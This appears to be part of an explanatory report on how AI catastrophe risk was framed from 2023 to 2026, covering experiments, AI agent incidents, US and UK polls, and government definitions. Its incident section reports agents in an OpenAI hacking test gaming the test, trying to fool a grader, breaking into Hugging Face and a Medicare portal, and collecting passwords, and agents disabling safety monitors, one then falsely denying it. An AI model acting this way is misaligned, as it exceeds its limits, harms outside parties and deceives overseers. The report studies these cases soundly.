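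The suspicion returned in September 2026, when critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and bring in regulation that would protect them from competitors. Nolan reported that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic might be valued at almost $2 trillion. Coxon, who had just given up his job, denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt". VandeHei and Allen, who had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months, also thought the fear was real. But sincerity rebuts only part of the accusation, because an honest warning that a product may soon outthink everyone can still attract investors.

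### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who have just read about extinction worry less about present harms, as they should if extinction talk distracts the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

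Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

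In every group, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, and thought AI was more capable of causing those harms. They expected the impact of each to be about equally large. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

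| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 |
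| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few results will look meaningful by chance, so they also applied a stricter test. Only the increase in February clearly passed it. The drop in May, the one result that fits the distraction charge, narrowly failed the test and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

This is good evidence that reading a few extinction stories does not make people dismiss bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer who takes extinction seriously, points out that Hoes called the danger "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. Any prejudice she had would presumably have favoured the opposite finding.

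The experiments provide much less evidence about newsrooms and legislatures. Participants can rate both dangers highly, but editors have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. Participants also read their five headlines once, while the critics were worried about years of coverage. Surveying readers also cannot show whether executives gained influence over the rules. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

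A direct test of crowding out would track the number of stories, hearings and bills about present harms as extinction warnings became more prominent. Ryazanov and colleagues come closest to doing this for press coverage, and they found that stories about fraud and abuse were also increasing. But nearly all the articles they studied predate the extinction statement.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that extinction warnings hardly move the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, and that they become more concerned when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Ten months later, Coxon's post about extinction reached millions, which counts somewhat against their argument, though their claim was about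 lasting public action rather than a week of headlines.

### Human failings and the chance to stop

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the view that AI is dangerous only because of human failings, such as recklessness, belief in hype, or giving a machine the wrong instructions. If so, society could work on those failings rather than on superintelligence. They reply that nearly any disaster with a machine involves some human failing, so the claim risks being true but uninformative, and that people need to study the worst cases to learn which failings matter most.

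Disagreements about extinction are mostly not about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about extinction, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent for jobs. The differences were mainly over forecasts and causes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expected gradual progress, with defences improving along the way, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expected no second chance after a failure. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable. One podcast is a narrow sample, but this evidence suggests that events could settle part of the dispute.

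One such question is whether people would have time to stop a dangerous machine. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though he later became more worried. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy could run without human workers, which would leave many opportunities to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could make money, manipulate people and get round such obstacles. Their answer follows if the machine is as capable as the definition of superintelligence requires, but it does not show that anyone will build such a machine before people notice the danger.

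The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares want the same thing, although they think the danger is far more serious than he does. But a company that follows this advice can't make its competitors follow it too, as in the race that Coxon described.

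## How real incidents with AI agents were described, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some of the people who tried it. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first. Journalists called the chatbot "unhinged", as if it had a disturbed mind. Microsoft described something closer to a malfunction, saying that very long conversations could confuse the system and that it sometimes copied the tone of the questions. The company limited conversations to five questions each.

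Bing's chatbot could write threats but couldn't carry them out. By 2026, AI agents could act on other people's computers, and companies, investigators, reporters and a prime minister had to describe what the agents did there.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. To measure what they could do, it ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its programs are impossible to break into in the required way.

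The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had found a way to leave one another messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the group got into its servers and some private records.

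The agents were trying to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They spent much of the next few days trying to find out how this grader worked and how to fool it, which led to the attack. OpenAI had never installed the grader, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and passed.

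METR had an AI model look at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and list the reasons they gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results closely.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader, or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
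| Obtaining shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents recognised that the attack was not part of their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it. A few agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that read about the break-in and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another agent asked the group if it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. The agent that had found the passwords for the attack vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person.

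### "Warning shot" and "rogue"

Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing which AI model was behind it, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. Nobody had sent the agents, but until then a reader would naturally have assumed that somebody was misusing them.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The phrase implies that the real danger is still to come and that every developer has a lesson to learn, but it leaves out who was careless. OpenAI also wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is true of the attack, although people had told the agents to hack and had unknowingly given many of them impossible tasks. OpenAI was franker in the rest of its account. It admitted that it had not been running its monitors on these tests, and calculated that its current monitors would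 have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It traced the attack partly to reward hacking, which it illustrated with the boat that circled in the lagoon in 2016.

Fortune (2026) described a "rogue AI incident" in which agents "escaped" OpenAI's control. Calling the agents "rogue" attributes both the cause and the blame to them. The word is accurate in that they knowingly went beyond their limits, but a rogue usually acts for itself, and most of these agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test. Some agreed to end their own runs early, and probably fail, so that the others could learn something about the grader, which Omohundro's chess robot would have had no reason to do.

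The investigators mostly used narrower terms, such as "unsanctioned" and "out of scope". In a separate report, METR (2026) grades incidents for overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its limits) and deceptiveness (what it did to hide this). The July attack was an extreme case of overreach. The agents worked hard to deceive the grader they imagined, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst exceptions, an agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. METR called this "straightforwardly malicious and deceptive", which is fair as a description of the act, though an agent can do such a thing to get a good mark without wishing anyone harm.

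None of this looks like a malfunction, because the agents did skilled work for days. It was also not a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, because the agents wrote down that they were exceeding their task. The investigators reported no sign that the agents wanted to do harm for its own sake, which malice would require.

The investigators could easily have missed something. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period up to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from a single week. It had cut off access to the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, so nobody could query it. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, even though the other 5 percent or so of the attackers ran on that model. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and that it had glossed over the harmful code without making clear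 how deceptive the code was.

### The Australian prime minister's complaint

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government website in June. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Albanese said the government did not, at that stage, believe the agent had seen personal information.

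Albanese called the hack "unacceptable" and described it in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). He also complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about how late the company had disclosed it. He said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

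He might have said much the same to a chemical company after a leak. The complaint treats the agent as a dangerous product and holds its maker responsible both for what the agent does and for warning people promptly. Its great advantage is that people can make it without settling what the agent wanted, but it doesn't explain why the agent broke in. OpenAI may not have been responsible for the whole delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported on emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra.

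### Over-persistence or a hidden goal

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents doing routine programming weakened the systems the company uses to detect misbehaviour. On 3 October an agent that was repairing software switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a monitor while moving a program, to match an existing version it was using as a template. That agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards.

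OpenAI suggested that its agents may have disabled their safety monitors through "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent is too determined to finish its task, but admitted that it had no "satisfying explanation". "Benign" makes the behaviour sound like excessive diligence, for which nobody is much to blame. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026) continued "and then lied about it", which implies that the agent intended to deceive. Both descriptions go beyond the evidence. The agent's denial was false, but it was a lie only if the agent knew that, and AI models also misreport their own work by mistake. Zorz's headline, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), is closer to what OpenAI reported, because the agents reasoned their way to permission that nobody had given them. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI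 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

These explanations predict different behaviour. An over-persistent agent breaks rules that prevent it from finishing its task. It should mostly follow the rules if it can finish the task, or if it gets credit for reporting that the task is impossible. It should also leave a monitor alone when the monitor isn't in its way. An agent with a lasting hidden goal would weaken monitoring during unrelated tasks, even when this didn't help complete them, and would probably do so more often when it expected nobody to notice.

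The evidence from July mostly points to persistence rather than hostility. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI later found that giving a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. A fixed hostile aim should be harder to suppress than that, though an agent that knew when to hide such an aim would produce the same result.

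More troublingly, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group. Omohundro had predicted that machines with almost any goal would seek such things. But these agents seem to have picked up the aim from one another within days, so it may not have outlasted the message board.

In other cases, unclear instructions are a simpler explanation. During a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two "unsanctioned actions" outside the simulated network it was supposed to attack. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet, and OpenAI reports that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause.

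METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the questions that would do most to settle the matter: whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents, ideally in investigations led by independent researchers. OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

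Investigators will depend heavily on what agents write while they reason. The July agents tried to falsify records of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they thought no grader would read it. Later agents may not assume this.

### The case for an ordinary security failure

Some security specialists thought the discussion of what the agents wanted was irrelevant. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from Recorded Future, a company that tracks computer threats, complains of "inflated claims" about such events. The analyst firm Forrester called the incident a "facepalm". OpenAI had given its models a goal that rewarded hacking and made them less likely to refuse, and neither the test nor the isolated computers it ran on kept them inside the intended boundary. This account attributes the incident to poor containment and blames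 OpenAI's managers, roughly as California has done in a lawsuit.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The monitors were off, and the Hugging Face passwords were exposed on the internet. These failures have familiar remedies that would work regardless of the agents' goals.

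But ordinary security measures assume that the threat is an outside intruder or a careless or dishonest employee. In this case, the software being tested looked for security holes itself and found some that nobody had known about. Fixing known holes doesn't stop agents from finding others, so OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents.

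OpenAI had already tried treating the problem as an ordinary security failure. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed one of its internal servers. The security team closed a hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase a message board the agents had been using. Another team had seen an agent using such a board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not realise that it existed or what it meant, and they let the tests resume. On 8 July the agents set up a new board, which they used for the attack, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face.

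## What polls on AI catastrophe measure

In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings from inside the AI companies, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity. Most said it worried them, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question.

Survey researchers in the 1960s and 1970s asked whether computers were frightening or made mistakes. Pollsters did not begin asking whether computers might wipe people out until around 2015, when Hawking and Musk were in the news. In 2015, Monmouth University asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. The share was 55 percent when Monmouth asked again in early 2023.

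In April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. A commenter in an online discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, thought the wording probably biased the answers. Just before this question, the poll had also asked people about the letter and its mention of "profound risks".

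To address such criticism, YouGov polled another 1,000 people within days. This time YouGov asked first about extinction from any cause, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among nine possible threats. The total was again 46 percent, so the first result was not just an effect of the preceding questions.

### Three questions and three headlines

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, put 73 percent in its headline. Two weeks earlier, *Politico* had published a poll by the London firm Public First. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that poll's result as "about two-thirds", though the answers add up to 63 percent. A year before that, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found 53 percent.

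| Poll | What people had to judge | Answers | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026, US adults | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very concerned 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% | 73% concerned |
| *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | How large the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
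| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025, 1,770 US adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future | Very likely 20%, somewhat likely 34%, not very likely 32%, not likely at all 14% | 53% think it likely |

A person who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, which is close to the figure Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave, could honestly give three polls answers that seem to conflict. She would surely be concerned, so Quinnipiac would count her in its 73 percent. She would probably call the risk moderate or significant, which would put her in *Politico*'s 63 percent. But a 10 percent chance is not likely, so Yahoo and YouGov would count her among the people who did not expect it.

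The polls also differ in their wording and answer options. It is much easier to doubt that AI "will" destroy humanity than to rule out that a future system "could potentially" threaten survival. Yahoo and YouGov also left out a "not sure" option for this question. When they asked in the same survey whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13 percent chose "not sure", so some of the answers in the table were probably guesses.

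SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, cites the 53 percent from October 2025 and the 63 percent from September 2026, and concludes that the warnings that month "did move the numbers". They may have, but these two polls can't show it because they used different questions.

Even polls that use the word "likely" can produce different results. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said in late May and early June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, about half the Yahoo/YouGov figure. The Argument polled voters rather than all adults, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference.

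The polls are closer together on the strongest answers. Seventeen percent told *Politico*'s pollsters that destruction was almost certain, and 20 percent told Yahoo and YouGov that it was very likely. These figures are the best starting point for estimating how many Americans firmly expect a catastrophe. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, depends on counting everyone who saw a moderate risk.

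A question's wording can also suggest an answer. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", such as developing nuclear or biological weapons or blackmailing users. Sixty-three percent said yes and 17 percent said no, a surprisingly high share given that the question asked only about what could happen.

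Some changes of wording make very little difference, however. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57 percent when the question gave no arguments, 61 percent when it mentioned the open letter, and 60 percent when it also mentioned the letter's critics. All three versions asked about the same proposal, whereas the polls in the table asked people to judge different things.

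### Harm by people and harm by machines

Quinnipiac also asked Americans which concerned them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose people and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, even though most of the news that month was about machines acting by themselves.

Respondents who feared both dangers had to choose one, so more than a third could have been worried about AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

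Neither answer offered in Quinnipiac's poll describes a malfunction. Someone who feared a faulty program in a power grid would have had to choose misuse by people or AI acting on its own, or give no opinion, as 12 percent did. Someone who feared Wiener's bottle factory, which does exactly what its owner asked, would have had the same problem. The result is informative about fears of misuse and autonomy, but it cannot show whether people have stopped worrying about computers that break.

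Most people polled want AI kept under human control. AP-NORC Center (2026) interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers. A truck driver from Minnesota told the reporters that his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks on the interstate, day and night. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 86 percent of likely voters surveyed in June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. That result is not surprising, although the institute campaigns on the subject.

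Public opinion on what to do about AI is more moderate than headlines about extinction suggest. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

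*Politico*'s pollsters offered only two options, and 48 percent chose a pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Anyone who wanted slower progress had to pick one of these or give no answer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Support for stopping ranged from 30 percent to just under two thirds, and was lowest when people could choose to slow down instead.

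### Changes since 2023 and the split between liberals and conservatives

The best way to measure change is to repeat the same question, as YouGov has done since 2023. MarketingProfs reported that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. A poll of this size has a margin of error of about four points, so the six-point rise was only just larger than chance would explain.

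By 2026, concern about AI ending humanity had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. Three years later, 61 percent of liberals were concerned, compared with 44 percent of conservatives. Conservatives' concern may have fallen and risen again in between, since concern among Americans as a whole dropped by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024.

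President Trump is an obvious part of the explanation. He has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, which gives conservatives who trust him a reason to discount those warnings and liberals who distrust him a reason to take them seriously. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

People may also use the question to express what they think of AI in general. *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (Fox News, April 2026) reported that 53 percent of Republicans viewed AI favourably, while 61 percent of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. A voter who dislikes the industry, its data centres and its owners may tell a pollster that he is concerned about extinction without having thought much about it.

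Supporters of the party out of power may also be gloomier about the future in general. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. But this is weak evidence, because many respondents were probably thinking of AI anyway.

These explanations are compatible, and two data points aren't enough to tell them apart. An experiment could do more to separate them, for example by showing people the same warning attributed to either a Republican or a Democratic politician.

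The split is also much wider on some questions than on others:

| Question | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (*Politico*, September 2026) | 70% | 60% |
| AI development should pause (*Politico*, September 2026) | 58% | 44% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September 2026) | 53% | 29% |

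The first row comes from YouGov (2026) and the last from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call destruction "almost certain".

Some opinions barely changed in September. In the poll that ended on 1 June, 65 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. At the end of September, after the resignation at Anthropic and Amodei's essay, 64 percent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The wording and the pollsters differ, but a large shift would probably still have shown up. Quinnipiac also found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March.

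### Polls outside the United States

In a 2016 poll for the British Science Association, 36 percent of Britons thought AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. On 10 September 2026, YouGov asked Britons whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". Someone who puts the chance at 10 percent could reasonably give either answer, so YouGov's question measures something different again from the three American ones. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that concern was growing at the time.

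Outside the United States, pollsters have mostly asked about AI in general. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans were more concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey. The median across the 25 countries was 34 percent, and South Korea's share was 16 percent. Americans are therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the world thinks, but they have answered most of the polls about extinction.

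### How deep the fear goes

Many people in the Yahoo/YouGov survey seem not to have thought their answers through. Sixty-one percent said it was likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 percent said it was likely to become too advanced for people to control. These add up to 124 percent, so at least 24 percent must have called both predictions likely, though the two are hard to reconcile. Fifty-three percent thought AI would probably destroy humanity, but only 47 percent expected its effect on humanity to be mostly negative.

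YouGov found something similar in 2023. Its second poll first asked about the end of the human race without naming a threat, and 43 percent were concerned. It then asked about AI causing the end of the human race, and slightly more, 46 percent, were concerned, although extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI. Naming a danger seems to make people more worried about it.

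AI ranked fifth among the threats in that poll. Two thirds of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war. Fifty-three percent were concerned about a pandemic and 52 percent about climate change. AI came just ahead of an act of God (42 percent) and an asteroid (37 percent). A quarter were concerned about an alien invasion, which suggests that people easily say yes to such questions.

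By October 2026, AI ranked much higher in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* that harm from AI to politics came third and harm to the economy seventh, both ahead of a loved one becoming seriously ill. Such a ranking reflects how many people share a fear, not how intensely each person feels it. Neither AI item was about extinction, and a Chapman researcher warned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

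Only 6 percent of the voters The Argument polled that summer named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put it in their top two, which leaves only about 2 percent who expected extinction and ranked AI that high. SmarterArticles also argues that AI is a low priority for the public, citing Gallup's March 2026 list of 16 national worries, which did not include AI. That is weaker evidence, because people cannot choose a worry they were not offered.

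In most polls on extinction, the pollster brings up the end of humanity first. Open-ended questions avoid this problem. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone instead of choosing from a list, so they could raise whatever concerned them.

In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools fairly or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. Using AI may make people more afraid of it, but age probably explains part of the difference. Adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those over 65, and they were more worried about extinction in general.

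Using a chatbot doesn't prove that someone's fear of AI is insincere. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 85% of chatbot users had found them helpful, and one person giving up chatbots does almost nothing to slow AI down. Many people who worry about the climate still drive to work. In the online discussion of YouGov's first poll, a commenter pointed out that Europe's green parties had not surged even though over half of young people in one survey thought climate change doomed humanity.

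Protesting takes more time and effort than answering a poll, so it is a harder test of public concern. SmarterArticles reports that about 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026, which PauseAI, one of the organisers, called the largest ever held about AI safety. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that almost half of the US public disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

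Weakly held opinions can strengthen quickly. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, compared AI with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. The Argument asked voters for their top two issues a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its 6 percent figure may already be out of date.

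## What governments did with each description of the danger, 2023 to 2026

Few American voters ranked AI among their main concerns in the summer of 2026, but governments had been describing the danger in official texts since 2023. A law has to define the harm it covers, so these texts show which description of the danger a government accepted and which harms it left out.

### From safety to security

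In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, approved the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the most capable AI might bring substantial risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They also saw potential for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional".

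Governments could use the word "unintentional" to discuss machines that escape control without calling them hostile, much as Amodei and colleagues had used "accident" in 2016. The signatories did not mention extinction or superintelligence, although the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement five months earlier. They cited accelerating investment only as a reason for urgency. The United States and China would have found it hard to agree on a text that named their own competition as a danger.

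The declaration was not binding, but Britain used the summit to start work that continued afterward. A ministerial statement published by UK Parliament mentions a new AI Safety Institute to test models and a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, the forerunner of the International AI Safety Reports.

The focus had moved away from safety by the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text dealt too little with national security.

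Three days after the summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave as reasons the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a human culprit. A new team would study criminal misuse, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek recalled that the institute's goal in 2023 had been to "explore all the risks".

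Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", although its new name suggests that Britain's concern had shifted from loss of control to misuse. Ten days later, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he told MPs that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves", citing Bengio's 2025 report. The institute also continued to test how models behave.

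Critics of extinction warnings had feared that present harms would drop off the official agenda, and bias is a documented case. However, weapons and crime replaced it, and crime includes fraud, which is also a present harm.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw a turn towards military uses of AI. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, it pointed to the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory. The government stressed economic growth, arguing that public confidence would help AI spread through the economy, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. It never gave following Vance's lead as a reason for the change, which officials had probably prepared before he spoke.

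### What counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, borrowed a phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. One of the Act's recitals, the passages that explain a law's purpose, says that international approaches had identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". But recitals create no duties, and the EU was already negotiating rules for general-purpose models before the summit.

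The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps them show that they comply. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state.

| Legal term | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
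| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | An "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | An escape that has none of these results |
| Loss of control (EU code of practice) | People losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model | Harm done by an obedient model, some of which the code lists separately |
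| "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) | A foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evades control | Damage that builds up through many smaller incidents |
| "Critical safety incident" (SB 53) | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Most escapes that injure nobody |

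All of these definitions can apply to a machine that is neither hostile nor malfunctioning. California's legislators accepted much of Wiener and Omohundro's argument, since a model that evades control can count as a catastrophic risk whatever its goal. But the state learns of a loss of control mainly when someone is hurt. SB 53 also does little about the slow, accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh described, because the harm must come from a single incident.

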